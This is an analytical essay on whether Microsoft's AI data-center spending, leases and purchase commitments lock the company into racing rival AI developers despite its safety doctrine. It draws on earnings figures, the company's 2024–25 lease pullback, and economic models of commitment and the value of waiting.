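# Whether Microsoft's AI data-center spending commits it to racing whatever its safety doctrine says

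## Microsoft's AI spending and the argument that it forces a race

Microsoft, an American software company, has become one of the largest builders of data centers for artificial intelligence. In the three months to September 2026 it spent $45.2 billion, most of it on computer chips. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, has said that the company will not build systems it cannot control. According to one argument, the spending makes that promise hard to keep, because a company that has invested this much in computing power must keep selling it, which requires AI models to keep improving, and so the company will race its rivals whatever its safety doctrine says.

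Microsoft has three roles in the AI industry, and the argument applies differently to each. The largest is renting out computers. Like Amazon and Google, Microsoft is a hyperscaler, a company that runs data centers worldwide and sells the use of them. Its rental business, Azure, took in more than $100 billion in the year to June 2026, up 41 percent, chief executive Satya Nadella told investors on the July earnings call (Microsoft, 2026). Azure customers run databases and ordinary business software as well as AI, and those who want AI can choose from more than 11,000 models, including the latest from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI.

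Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. When OpenAI became a for-profit company in late 2025, Microsoft took a stake worth roughly $135 billion and kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, according to the New York Times article *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026). OpenAI is a large customer too, and accounted for about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026.

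Finally, Microsoft builds its own models through Suleyman's division, Microsoft AI (MAI). On the July call, Nadella counted more than a dozen new ones, including the division's first reasoning model, and presented them mainly as cheap to run. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October 2026 call, describes the aim as following within three to six months of the leading models at a fraction of the training cost. Nadella has nonetheless treated this work as necessary, saying in October 2025 that "we have to fund our own R&D and model capability" because it will set the company apart in the long run (CRN Asia, *Microsoft Q1 earnings*).

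### The spending

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Microsoft's figure also includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July to June, so fiscal 2025 ended in June 2025.

The series below starts with a plan that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced in *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025). The quarterly figures come from earnings calls. The source for the quarter to September 2025 is the transcript published by Microsoft (2025), and the sources for the results of 28 October 2026 are Martin's article and a Reuters report on CNA.

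| Period | Amount | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | about $80 billion | Plan, for AI data centers | Microsoft |
| Quarter to September 2025 | $34.9 billion | Reported capex | Microsoft |
| Quarter to June 2026 | $41 billion | Reported capex | Microsoft |
| Quarter to September 2026 | $45.2 billion | Reported capex | Martin |
| Calendar 2026, forecast in July | about $175 billion | Forecast | Microsoft |
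| Calendar 2026, forecast in October | about $170 billion | Forecast | Martin |

Microsoft's capital spending has not risen steadily. Reuters put it at $118.1 billion for the first nine months of fiscal 2026, which implies about $32 billion for the quarter to March, less than Microsoft spent in the quarter to September 2025.

Microsoft lowered its 2026 capital spending forecast twice because of an accounting change and late deliveries, not a retreat from building. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Soars After Results* (2026) reported that the forecast began the summer at roughly $190 billion. In July Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, lowered it to $175 billion because Microsoft had raised its estimate of its data centers' useful life from 15 years to 25. One test for a finance lease is whether it covers most of the building's useful life. A 15-year lease passes that test if the building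 is expected to last 15 years, but may not if it is expected to last 25. If the lease no longer qualifies as a finance lease, it becomes an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out of capex. Hood said that investment expectations were otherwise unchanged. The forecast fell again in October, to $170 billion, after outside companies were late in delivering data-center capacity that Microsoft had arranged to rent. Jonathan Neilson, who heads investor relations, attributed the shortfall to delays and not to any change of plan, and Hood expected spending to speed up in the first half of 2027.

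The same change makes the growth in quarterly capex look smaller than it probably is. Headline capex rose about 30 percent between the September quarters of 2025 and 2026, but finance leases fell from $11.1 billion to $7.4 billion on AlphaSense's figures. Everything else, chiefly chips, equipment and construction, rose nearly 60 percent, from $23.8 billion to $37.8 billion.

The longest-range figure reported for Microsoft's data-center expansion is an increase from about 12 gigawatts of capacity to about 38 by 2032. (A gigawatt is a unit of electrical power, which the industry uses to describe how much computing its sites can support.) Bloomberg News reported the plan on 10 September 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters relayed the report in a story that CNA ran as *Microsoft plans 38 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032* (2026), without an immediate reply from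 Microsoft. According to DonanımHaber's *Yavaşlama yok*, a Turkish account of the story, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw said the planning figures were not accurate and gave no others beyond those in the latest results. Bloomberg's own sources cautioned that the projections could change with regulation, technology and long construction times, according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft Eyes Massive Data Center Push To Triple Computing Power*. The 38-gigawatt figure is therefore best read as a disputed internal projection.

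If the projection is roughly right, the mix of capacity matters more to the question of racing than the total. Only about 2 of today's 12 gigawatts serve specialized AI chips, and Bloomberg's sources expected that share to reach about a third by 2032. That would mean some 12 or 13 gigawatts for AI, around six times as much as now, but more than half of the added capacity would go to general-purpose computing. The split is imprecise because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, also need ordinary processors. Nadella called these "just as important" for running agents as graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. The projection also leaves out the capacity that Microsoft rents from neoclouds, smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips.

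### Commitment, lock-in and racing

Much of the spending just described is not yet binding. Microsoft is committed only where it has already spent the money or signed a contract it cannot leave without paying. The $45.2 billion from the September quarter is therefore a commitment. The 38 gigawatts are not, and neither is the unspent part of the $170 billion, except where Microsoft has signed contracts for it. Capex can also understate Microsoft's commitments, because the leases that dropped out of its forecast in July were reclassified and are just as binding as before.

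Lock-in is a stronger condition than commitment. A firm is locked in when changing course would cost so much that it continues even when it has good reason to stop. Commitments can produce lock-in, but not always. A company that has signed an expensive lease may be able to sublet the building or pay the penalty for leaving. Whether Microsoft is locked in therefore depends on how the cost of changing course compares with the company's means and with its reason for changing. A serious danger in a new AI system would be a much stronger reason than a disappointing quarter.

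Racing means raising the capability of the most advanced models at a pace that rivals set. A company can race as a developer, by training such models itself, or as a supplier, by providing the computing power others use to train them. If MAI stopped all work on advanced models, Microsoft could still be racing as a supplier so long as OpenAI or Anthropic used its machines to train theirs. MAI's present aim of staying three to six months behind the leaders is harder to classify. It lets rivals set the pace, but releasing a model after the leaders release theirs does not by itself advance the most capable systems. It could still push the leaders to move faster if they feared losing customers to a cheaper model only months behind theirs.

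Smith also used the word "race" in his January 2025 post, but in a different sense, to describe a contest between the United States and China to spread their technology to other countries. He expected the fastest first mover to win. A company could compete hard in that contest without the newest models.

### The four premises

Investors have already put the financial half of the argument to Microsoft's executives. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, asked in October 2025 whether the industry was in a bubble, and in July 2026 he asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had built too many data centers. Nadella's answer to the later question mentioned 1873, the year when a boom in railroad building ended in a financial panic. Moerdler was asking about money, however, and not about safety. To get from his worry to a claim about racing takes further steps.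 Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Microsoft cannot undo its commitments cheaply.
2. Those commitments create pressure to sell computing capacity.
3. Selling that capacity requires ever more capable models.
4. Where this pressure meets the safety doctrine, the pressure wins.

The conclusion needs all four, and it could hold for Microsoft as a supplier while failing for Microsoft as a developer.

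The commitments would be costly to undo only if a large part of the money were already spent or owed under contracts with stiff exit terms, and if the assets were hard to resell, sublet or put to other work. Whether the cost is high also depends on the company's size. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, the earnings release of October 2026, reports operating income of $45.9 billion for a single quarter, so Microsoft might be able to bear a penalty that would bankrupt a small chip-rental company. Hood rejects the claim that the commitments are costly to undo, at least for future spending. She said in July that most of the money goes to processors with fairly short lead times, and that Microsoft would slow its purchases if demand changed. The leases it dropped in 2024 and 2025 offer some evidence of how easily it can back out of commitments to buildings.

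The claim about pressure to sell depends partly on whether Microsoft builds data centers before or after it has customers for them. In the argument, Microsoft builds first and then has to find buyers, because the bills arrive whether or not anyone rents the machines. Hood describes the opposite order. In October 2025 she told Moerdler that Microsoft already held nearly $400 billion of remaining performance obligation, which is contracted revenue for services not yet delivered. With that much business booked, she said, "we do need to spend." By September 2026 the figure was $677 billion. If Hood is right, Microsoft is spending to meet its contracts, and the pressure is to deliver what it has already sold rather than to fill idle machines. That pressure could bind the company just as firmly.

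Microsoft has said repeatedly that demand for its cloud exceeds its capacity. While that lasts, it could turn away a customer for safety reasons and expect to rent the same machines to someone else, provided they suit other work. During such a shortage, the premise would hold only if replacing the customer were slow or costly. It would be much easier to defend if capacity exceeded demand.

Even if Microsoft must sell its data-center capacity, it may not need ever more capable models to do so. Training stronger models uses a great deal of computing power, and those models may then attract more paying use. But Microsoft needs them only if it could not fill its data centers with existing models and ordinary cloud work. One figure from the July call looks like evidence against that premise. Nearly 90 percent of Microsoft's cloud revenue in fiscal 2026 came from customers other than the companies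 that build frontier models, the most advanced ones. The figure is not conclusive, because many of those customers may be paying for products that run on frontier models and may expect the models to keep improving.

The last premise holds only if Microsoft goes ahead with a system that its doctrine requires it to stop, when stopping would leave expensive machines idle or a large customer unserved. Microsoft might do so openly, or it might interpret its own test loosely enough that the system passes, which outsiders would find much harder to detect. The doctrine must also cover the case. If it limits only what Microsoft itself builds, Microsoft could supply computing power to customers who are racing each other without violating the doctrine, and its spending would not conflict with its safety commitments.

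The premise is that the pressure from spending is stronger than the safety doctrine, so showing that the pressure is large would not establish it. Better evidence would come from cases in which a company with comparable spending had a safety reason to stop, and either stopped or carried on.

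## Which of Microsoft's commitments could be undone, and at what cost

As of 30 June 2026, Microsoft was contractually obliged to pay $743.8 billion over the coming years, about a third of it by June 2027, according to its annual report for fiscal 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). These obligations range from chip orders that Microsoft will settle within months to leases that do not begin until fiscal 2033, and the cost of getting out of them varies just as widely.

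Pankaj Ghemawat argued in *Commitment* (1991) that companies stick to their strategies largely because they have made investments that are costly to reverse, usually in assets that are durable, specialized and hard to sell. By that standard a signed contract may commit a company to very little, because the cost of leaving is what the firm still owes minus what someone else would pay for the asset. If a firm owes $100 a month on a 20-year lease and another tenant would take it over for $100, leaving costs nothing. If the best offer is $60, leaving costs $40 a month until the lease ends. Ghemawat also described lock-out, which arises when a firm gives up something it cannot easily get back.

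### Chips and buildings already in place

Microsoft's servers, network equipment and software had cost it $215.9 billion by the end of June, up from $132.8 billion a year earlier. That includes ordinary cloud machines as well as AI chips. Microsoft has paid for most of this equipment and could switch it off without penalty, so leaving the AI race would cost it the difference between what it paid and what a buyer would offer.

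That gap may be fairly small now for the newest machines. More than a third of the equipment, by cost, was less than a year old in June, and it is in short supply. On Microsoft's July earnings call, Hood cited prices in the spot market, where companies buy capacity for immediate use, as a sign that demand exceeded supply. But selling tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment at once would push those prices down, and older chips would sell for much less.

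The price would also depend on why Microsoft was selling. If it stopped alone, for instance because MAI had built a system it could not control, other companies would still pay well for the chips and would use them to train models. If demand for AI collapsed, or if every large developer halted together, there would be many sellers and few buyers. Microsoft would therefore lose the least money on its chips when selling them did the least to slow the race.

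Buildings are harder to sell quickly. Microsoft lists $182.7 billion of buildings and improvements and $10.5 billion of land, again at cost and including its offices. Some of this is leased, since its total for property and equipment includes $82.7 billion of assets held under finance leases. A data center is specialized for computing but not for Microsoft, so a competitor short of capacity might pay a good price for one with a working grid connection. Microsoft does not report the value of its grid connections separately. They are probably scarce, because electricity shortages and local opposition have held up several AI data-center projects, according to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?*. That scarcity would help Microsoft sell a site but make the site harder to get back or replace later, and this lock-out may be a larger loss than a low sale price.

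Microsoft has also promised $34.6 billion for construction work, of which $29.8 billion falls due by June 2027. Hood said in July that the timing of much of its land and building investment was "quite flexible", and that Microsoft could finish a building and delay the chips meant for it. Delaying the chips would save most of the money because they cost far more than the building, but Microsoft can do this only with chips it has not yet ordered.

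### Contracts for capacity not yet delivered

Microsoft's purchase commitments came to $194.1 billion at the end of June, mostly for data centers, and 87 percent of that falls due within the fiscal year. The figure combines open purchase orders with take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it takes delivery.

These orders qualify Hood's assurance that Microsoft would slow its chip purchases if demand changed. The $169 billion due by June 2027 is about as much as Microsoft expects to spend on capex in all of calendar 2026. The comparison is loose, because some purchase commitments probably cover things that never count as capex, but it suggests that Microsoft settled most of the coming year's buying before the year began. Hood's assurance is more credible for the period after June 2027, because only $25.1 billion of the purchase commitments run past that date and Microsoft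 could decide most of its later chip spending afresh.

The cost of cancelling an order depends on terms that Microsoft does not report separately. A supplier might accept cancellation, keep a deposit or demand full payment. Microsoft could also take delivery and resell, which limits the loss while chips remain scarce. By Ghemawat's measure, these orders are large but shallow commitments, since they are hard to escape this year but most will have run out by next year.

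Leases, by contrast, require small payments now and very large ones later. Those that have already begun will cost $114.4 billion in total. Microsoft can leave some of them within a year, but the finance leases have an average of 13 years left.

The leases that have not yet begun are much larger, at $329.1 billion, and Microsoft signed most of them recently. Microsoft (2025) reported $92.7 billion of such leases in June 2025. The total was $196.6 billion by March 2026 and then rose by more than $130 billion in one quarter, by far the largest such jump Microsoft has reported, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Reports Over $130 Billion In New Data Center Leases*. The jump followed a pause in leasing through much of 2025. Whatever the leases require of Microsoft in 2030, it signed most of them when the present arguments about AI risk and overbuilding were already well under way.

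The headline figure probably overstates how much is binding. Most of the leases are for data centers, but some depend on conditions that Microsoft and its landlords have yet to meet, and Microsoft does not say what share. BTW Media cautions that such qualifiers limit what can be concluded from the total. If a condition is not met, Microsoft might be able to drop the lease at no cost.

Where a lease is binding, a tenant that abandons it usually owes the rent less whatever the landlord recovers from a new tenant. If all $329.1 billion were binding and new tenants covered 80 percent of the rent, leaving would cost Microsoft about $66 billion. If they covered half, it would cost about $165 billion, slightly more than the company's operating income for fiscal 2026. Both recovery rates are invented for illustration. Microsoft would pay either sum over many years, since the leases start at various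 points up to fiscal 2033 and last as long as 20 years. The smaller sum would be painful but affordable, while the larger, which would most likely accompany a general collapse in demand, comes much closer to lock-in.

Microsoft also rents finished computing capacity from neoclouds. In 2025 it signed a contract worth nearly $20 billion with Nebius for capacity into the 2030s, and it is one of CoreWeave's main customers, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026). Microsoft does not list these contracts separately in its annual report. Some are probably included in the leases that have not begun, because renting dedicated machines can count as a lease under accounting rules.

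Barchart's *Microsoft's Data Center Leases Crossed $100 Billion In Q4* (2026), an article for investors, uses public records to guess which leases are in that total. One candidate is a site at Sines in Portugal, where the neocloud Nscale committed €695 million in May 2026. Of that, €465 million is for a 200-megawatt building dedicated to Microsoft. Nscale plans to fill the building with more than 66,000 Nvidia chips from late 2027. Another candidate is a 900-megawatt campus that the developer Crusoe is building for Microsoft in Abilene, Texas. Microsoft has not confirmed either guess.

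Microsoft's contracts with neoclouds are probably strict, because a neocloud that puts up a building for one customer will want a contract the customer cannot easily leave. They are still modest for Microsoft. Paying for the entire Nebius contract and using none of it would cost less than half of Microsoft's operating income for the September quarter alone. Microsoft could also recover the money by renting the chips to Azure customers, if the contract allowed it. The suppliers are more exposed, since losing Microsoft's business could ruin a company that had borrowed to build for it.

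### The bill if Microsoft signed nothing more

Microsoft's annual report shows what the company would owe in fiscal 2027 if it had signed no new contracts after 30 June 2026. For later years, the report breaks payments down by year only for leases already running and debt principal, and gives a single total for everything else, so the figures for fiscal 2028 and 2029 need some assumptions.

The estimates below split the later purchase and construction payments equally between those two years and hold interest on debt at its 2027 level. They also divide the remaining $309.9 billion for leases that have not begun into ten equal annual amounts.

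| Obligation ($ billion) | Total | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028, estimate | Fiscal 2029, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | 194.1 | 169.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Construction | 34.6 | 29.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Leases already begun | 114.4 | 13.2 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| Leases not yet begun | 329.1 | 19.2 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Debt and interest | 71.7 | 10.7 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| All obligations | 743.8 | 241.9 | 58.9 | 59.1 |

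The assumption about how many years the lease payments are spread over matters most. Spreading them over 15 years would lower the fiscal 2028 bill to about $49 billion, and spreading them over seven would raise it to about $72 billion. In either case the bill falls by at least two thirds after the first year.

Microsoft would get almost no relief in fiscal 2027. It also owed $26.7 billion for property and equipment it had received but not paid for, which appears to come on top of the $241.9 billion. Its operations generated $182.9 billion of cash in fiscal 2026, and it held another $76.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it would need growth or some borrowing to pay everything and keep up its dividend. It seems able to manage this, since CNA reported that it had $18.6 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, in the September quarter. By fiscal 2028 the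 obligations would equal about a third of its fiscal 2026 operating cash.

On these numbers, Microsoft cannot cut its spending quickly but could cut it deeply within about a year. That counts against the premise that its commitments are too costly to undo, at least for a company of its size. A safety problem might require action sooner, but Microsoft could stop a dangerous system while still paying its suppliers. It would owe nearly the same sums whether its machines were training a frontier model, running a retailer's database or standing idle. If the contracts push Microsoft toward more capable AI, they do so because it needs revenue to cover the payments.

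### Whether the spending warns off rivals

A commitment that is hard to reverse can also be an advantage. In Avinash Dixit's 1980 article, *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, an established firm installs capacity before a rival decides whether to enter the market. Once the firm has paid for its capacity, each further unit of output costs it only the running expense, so it will produce more and accept a lower price than a firm that still has to buy machines. A rival that sees this may stay out of the market.

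In a simple invented example, the price is $100 minus $1 for each unit the two firms sell. A unit of capacity costs $30 to install and $10 to run, and a rival must also spend $300 to enter the market.

If neither firm has capacity beforehand, each sells 20 units at $60. The rival makes $400, or $100 after its entry cost, so it enters. If the established firm installs 30 units first, it will run all of them even if the rival enters, because running each one costs only another $10. The rival would then do best by selling 15 units, which would bring the price to $55. It would make $225, less than its $300 entry cost, so it stays out.

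The threat works only if the firm can't undo its investment. If it could sell spare capacity back for the full $30, every unit it kept running would in effect cost it $40 again. The firm would then cut back to 20 units when the rival entered, and a rival that foresaw this would enter.

Microsoft's spending fits the model poorly. Chips that it could resell in a shortage are a weak threat to rivals, and its long leases and buildings are a stronger one. But Hood has been telling investors how easily Microsoft could slow down, which is an odd thing to stress if the aim is to convince rivals that it cannot.

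Microsoft's rivals have not backed away either. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects its capital spending to pass $300 billion in 2027, according to UDN, although its spending exceeded the cash from its operations by $9.07 billion in the September quarter. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off* reported that Meta announced higher spending in October and that investors punished it. These companies may be responding to the same customer demand and paying little attention to Microsoft. If they are responding to Microsoft, they are matching it, so its commitments speed up the race, whereas in Dixit's model they would reduce the number of competitors.

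Even if the threat worked, it would only convince Amazon and Google that Microsoft will defend its share of the cloud business. Microsoft could do that with other companies' models or with ordinary computing, without committing MAI to train anything at a rival's pace.

### The spending shortfall of autumn 2026

Forecasts are Microsoft's least binding commitments. It can change one without penalty, though investors may be displeased. Microsoft's capex for the September quarter was about $5 billion below Hood's forecast. The company blamed late deliveries, which Hood told analysts concerned "GPU-as-a-Service contracts", or rentals of GPU computing power, according to Mint.

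A provider's delay can lower Microsoft's capex for a quarter because Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease when the equipment becomes available for its use. If equipment promised for September arrives in January, the full amount moves to a later quarter, but Microsoft still owes it. The late contracts were presumably finance leases, since a service that Microsoft paid for month by month would not have appeared in capex at all.

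The revised forecast for calendar 2026 supports this reading. It fell by $5 billion, almost exactly what Microsoft had failed to spend in the September quarter. To meet the new forecast, Microsoft would need to spend $51.9 billion in the December quarter, and Hood expected spending that quarter to exceed $50 billion. Microsoft had therefore left its plan for the quarter roughly unchanged and pushed the missing amount into 2027. According to UDN, Hood said the increase in early 2027 would come mainly from processors, including the higher cost of memory and storage, with the delayed outside capacity added on top.

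The explanation comes from Microsoft, which might describe the change in the same words if it wanted to slow down quietly. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell about 5 percent after the results, and shares in IREN, another neocloud, fell about 3 percent, but this could mean either that investors blamed the suppliers or that they feared Microsoft would buy less from them. The jump in leases a few months earlier is better evidence, because a company planning a retreat is unlikely to have added $130 billion of new obligations.

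The late capacity should arrive in the first half of 2027, and capex should rise then too. If neither happens, the delay will look more like Microsoft's decision. Long supply contracts often let a customer cancel when the supplier is late enough, so Microsoft may have kept some of these agreements when it could have left them. If it had wanted to slow down, it could have cancelled or declined capacity on offer, as it did with some data-center leases in 2024 and 2025.

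## The data-center leases Microsoft dropped in 2024 and 2025

After the middle of 2024, Microsoft almost stopped signing data-center leases. Over the following months, it let sites go to competitors and paused construction on some of its own land. Because this happened during an AI boom, it is some of the best evidence on whether the company can change course once it has started to expand.

Microsoft had a lot to cut. *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* (Patel, Ontiveros and Barkin, 2025) estimates that the company took more than 60 percent of all newly leased capacity between early 2023 and mid-2024. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on data-center construction. By June 2024 Microsoft had leased more future capacity than the four other large hyperscalers combined. The value of its construction contracts also tripled in fiscal 2024, to more than $35 billion, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft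 downshifts on data centers*. It owed about the same amount for construction in June 2026.

### What analysts reported and what Microsoft confirmed

Microsoft disclosed one of the first cuts itself, saying in late December 2024 that it was pausing the later phases of a large site at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Most of the other early reports came from the investment bank TD Cowen, whose analysts rely on channel checks, or inquiries with the landlords, brokers and suppliers who deal with a company. These checks can pick up a change months before the company reports it, but the people who answer see only their own dealings and may not know why a customer has changed its mind.

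On 21 February 2025 TD Cowen told clients that Microsoft had cancelled US leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" with at least two private operators. Gizmodo's *Analysts Notice Microsoft Quietly Cancelling Data Center Leases* quotes the bank's other signs of a retreat. Microsoft had dropped several negotiations over sites of more than 100 megawatts, given up at least five parcels of land, and let letters of intent for more than 1 gigawatt expire. A letter of intent records a tenant's plan to rent a site, usually without obliging it to do so. TD Cowen also thought that Microsoft was moving some of its foreign spending to the United States, which suggested "a material slowdown in international leasing", according to *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025).

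In its next note, on 26 March, TD Cowen gave a much larger figure, estimating that Microsoft had "walked away" from pending leases totalling 2 gigawatts in the United States and Europe over the previous six months, according to Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say*. Microsoft had also deferred or cancelled some existing leases in the past month. Babu (2025), in *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*, reported for Reuters that Google was taking over capacity abroad and Meta in the United States.

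Microsoft neither confirmed nor denied the cancellations. A spokesperson said the company might "strategically pace or adjust" its infrastructure in some areas but would grow strongly in all regions. DCD (2025), a trade publication, noted that Microsoft had given an identical statement in February. Jordan Klein, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, had called the February news "business as usual" for a company spending $80 billion a year, and pointed out that many of the leases had never been signed.

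In April 2025 Microsoft confirmed that it was halting early work on a $1 billion data-center project in Licking County, Ohio, according to O'Brien (2025), in *Microsoft is shelving plans for a $1 billion Ohio AI data center*. It already owned the land and planned to keep two of the three sites as farmland. Noelle Walsh, who runs Microsoft's cloud operations, wrote that the company was "slowing or pausing some early-stage projects" but did not name the others. Engadget's *Microsoft is reportedly walking back some data center plans* reports that sources had told Bloomberg of delays or withdrawals in Indonesia, Britain, Australia, Illinois, North Dakota and Wisconsin.

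At the end of April, Patel and colleagues argued that the market had misread the 2-gigawatt figure. They wrote that it covered only letters of intent, that Microsoft had actually dropped far more than 2 gigawatts of those, and that it had kept about 5 gigawatts of binding leases due to start between 2025 and 2028. They thought it was more important that Microsoft had frozen 1.5 gigawatts of projects on its own sites that were due to open in 2025 and 2026. Their evidence included photographs of US sites that had made little progress despite having power and permits. The photographs are better evidence than a landlord's impression, but pictures of a few sites cannot establish the total.

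*Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, November 2025) estimates that the whole reduction cut more than 3.5 gigawatts from the capacity Microsoft would otherwise have built by 2028. The reports below overlap, so adding up their figures would count some sites twice.

| Reported change | Size | What Microsoft gave up or delayed | Source | Confirmed by Microsoft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
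| Pause at Mount Pleasant | Later phases | Construction on its own site | O'Brien | Yes |
| US lease cancellations | About 200 megawatts | Leases | Babu | No |
| Withdrawals in the US and Europe | 2 gigawatts | Pending leases | Bisnow | No |
| Pause in Licking County | $1 billion | Early work on its own land | O'Brien | Yes |
| Freeze on its own projects due in 2025 and 2026 | 1.5 gigawatts | Construction on its own sites | Patel and colleagues | Only in general terms |
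| Total reduction by 2028 | Over 3.5 gigawatts | Planned capacity | Ontiveros and colleagues | No |

### Why Microsoft pulled back

In its March note, TD Cowen attributed the withdrawal from new leases largely to Microsoft's decision not to support additional training by OpenAI, and it took the cancellations and deferrals as a sign that Microsoft had more capacity than its demand forecast required. These explanations are compatible, because Microsoft had planned much of its expansion around OpenAI. In January 2025 the two companies agreed that OpenAI could build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. If Microsoft no longer expected to host that work, it would have needed fewer sites.

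OpenAI may also have left because Microsoft was slow to build. Ontiveros and colleagues noted that the first phase in Wisconsin was still not operating more than two years after work began, while Oracle, a rival cloud provider, started a site in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024 and opened it in September 2025. If they are right, Microsoft lost some of this business before it could decide whether to turn it down. They also thought Microsoft let the business go partly by choice, because OpenAI would have made up nearly half of Azure's revenue within a few years had Microsoft won all of its contracts.

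Nadella gave his own explanation in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can). Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, joined the interview and asked why Microsoft had stopped work on sites it had planned to use.

Nadella said that Microsoft wanted fungible capacity, which it could switch between training models, serving them to users and other work, and that it wanted this capacity in the right places. A very large site in Texas would be of little use to some European customers, for example, because they cannot legally send their data there for processing. He also did not want Microsoft to become "a hoster for one company", with most of its business depending on a single customer.

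His other reason was how quickly Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, was replacing its designs. Nadella did not want to be stuck with "four or five years of depreciation on one generation". Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over its useful life as a yearly charge against profit. If Microsoft bought most of its chips in one year, it would still be taking that charge while its rivals installed better ones.

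That is a stronger reason to delay buying chips than to give up a building, which lasts much longer. Nadella answered that new generations of chips need very different power and cooling, so a building designed for one may suit the next badly. This is plausible for the building itself, but a site with land and a grid connection could serve several generations.

Dylan Patel also asked why Microsoft had not built the capacity anyway and used it for its own products. Nadella said Microsoft might want to build elsewhere, and asked, "do I really want to overbuild three and a half [gigawatts] in 2027" when it could spread the building over 2027 and 2028. So although he denied that Microsoft had simply decided not to build, he was partly concerned about building too much too soon.

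Nadella had been more direct in February 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Satya Nadella — Microsoft’s AGI plan & quantum breakthrough*, published the same week as TD Cowen's first note. He predicted that "there will be overbuild", since companies and governments would all race to add energy and computing power. He was "thrilled" that Microsoft would be leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028, because the building boom would lower prices. His prediction was about the industry, and he did not say that Microsoft had too much capacity. But a company that expects space to be cheaper in two years has little reason to sign long leases now.

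Bloomberg's sources inside Microsoft told a similar story in September 2026, saying that Hood had worried about overbuilding and that many executives later regretted the pause, according to 李's *算力短缺倒逼AI基建扩张，微软拟将数据中心容量提高两倍至38GW*, a Chinese account of the Bloomberg report. Overall, the evidence favors TD Cowen's explanations. Nadella's points about location and flexibility are probably sincere descriptions of what Microsoft wanted to build next, but he made them nine months later, when a shortage had already made the pause look like a mistake.

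### The value of waiting

*Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, shows why a company may be right to delay an investment that looks profitable. If the company cannot recover the money and will soon know more about demand, the option to wait is valuable. Building now gives up that option, so the expected profit has to be large enough to make up for its value.

Suppose a company can build two data centers for $100 million each and could not resell either. The first already has customers waiting and will earn $130 million over its life. The second will earn $160 million if demand booms and $60 million if it does not, and the company thinks these outcomes equally likely. All sums are in today's money.

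If the company builds both now, its expected profit is $40 million, with $30 million coming from the data center that has waiting customers and $10 million from the uncertain one, which will earn $110 million on average. If it instead delays the uncertain one for a year, it can build only in a boom. It then has a 50% chance of making $60 million and otherwise spends nothing, for an expected profit of $30 million. This raises the expected profit from both to $60 million. Waiting adds $20 million because it removes the 50% chance of losing $40 million on the uncertain data center.

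Waiting also costs the company a year of revenue, and if demand booms, it may have to pay more for land and chips because others want them too. In this example, waiting is still the better choice as long as the delay reduces the profit in a boom by less than $40 million. Beyond that, the company should build both at once. If it could resell an unwanted building for the full $100 million, it would gain nothing by waiting, since building early would carry no risk of loss.

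The argument that spending forces Microsoft to race also relies on that spending being irreversible. But irreversibility gives a company a reason to hold back before it commits. Microsoft's pause is roughly what Dixit and Pindyck would recommend to a company unsure whether AI demand would last.

Microsoft's ability to resume a project depended on what it had paused. In Ohio and Wisconsin it owned the land and could start again later. It resumed at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where its first Fairwater data center, one of a group designed for training AI models, became fully operational in June 2026, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth*. When Microsoft let a letter of intent lapse and Google or Meta took the site, it saved the cost of the lease but lost the chance to lease the site later, which is the lock-out that Ghemawat described.

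### What the pause cost

Microsoft did not have enough capacity to meet booming demand for its cloud and AI services. Asianet Newsable reported that the online retailer Temu signed a large deal with Oracle because Microsoft could not supply capacity in the regions Temu wanted. In August 2026 a shortage of servers contributed to an eight-hour outage at GitHub, Microsoft's service for software developers, which then turned to Amazon's cloud for help. Microsoft also planned to cap the time Xbox subscribers could spend streaming games.

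The pause was only partly responsible for Microsoft's shortage of computing capacity. Nadella has also blamed shortages of electricity and of buildings ready for chips, and Microsoft might have struggled to connect some of the paused sites in time. Still, the sites it froze in early 2025 were due to open in 2025 and 2026, so they would probably have helped.

Prices did not fall as Nadella had expected. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, August 2026) estimates that large amounts of computing power available soon could rent for as much as $50 billion per gigawatt per year, compared with around $12 billion at ordinary rental rates. Microsoft had planned to lease cheaply in 2027 and 2028 but was instead competing for whatever it could find. This suggests that Microsoft underestimated the cost of delay, though it does not prove that pausing was a mistake at the time, because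 waiting can be sensible even if demand then turns out to be strong.

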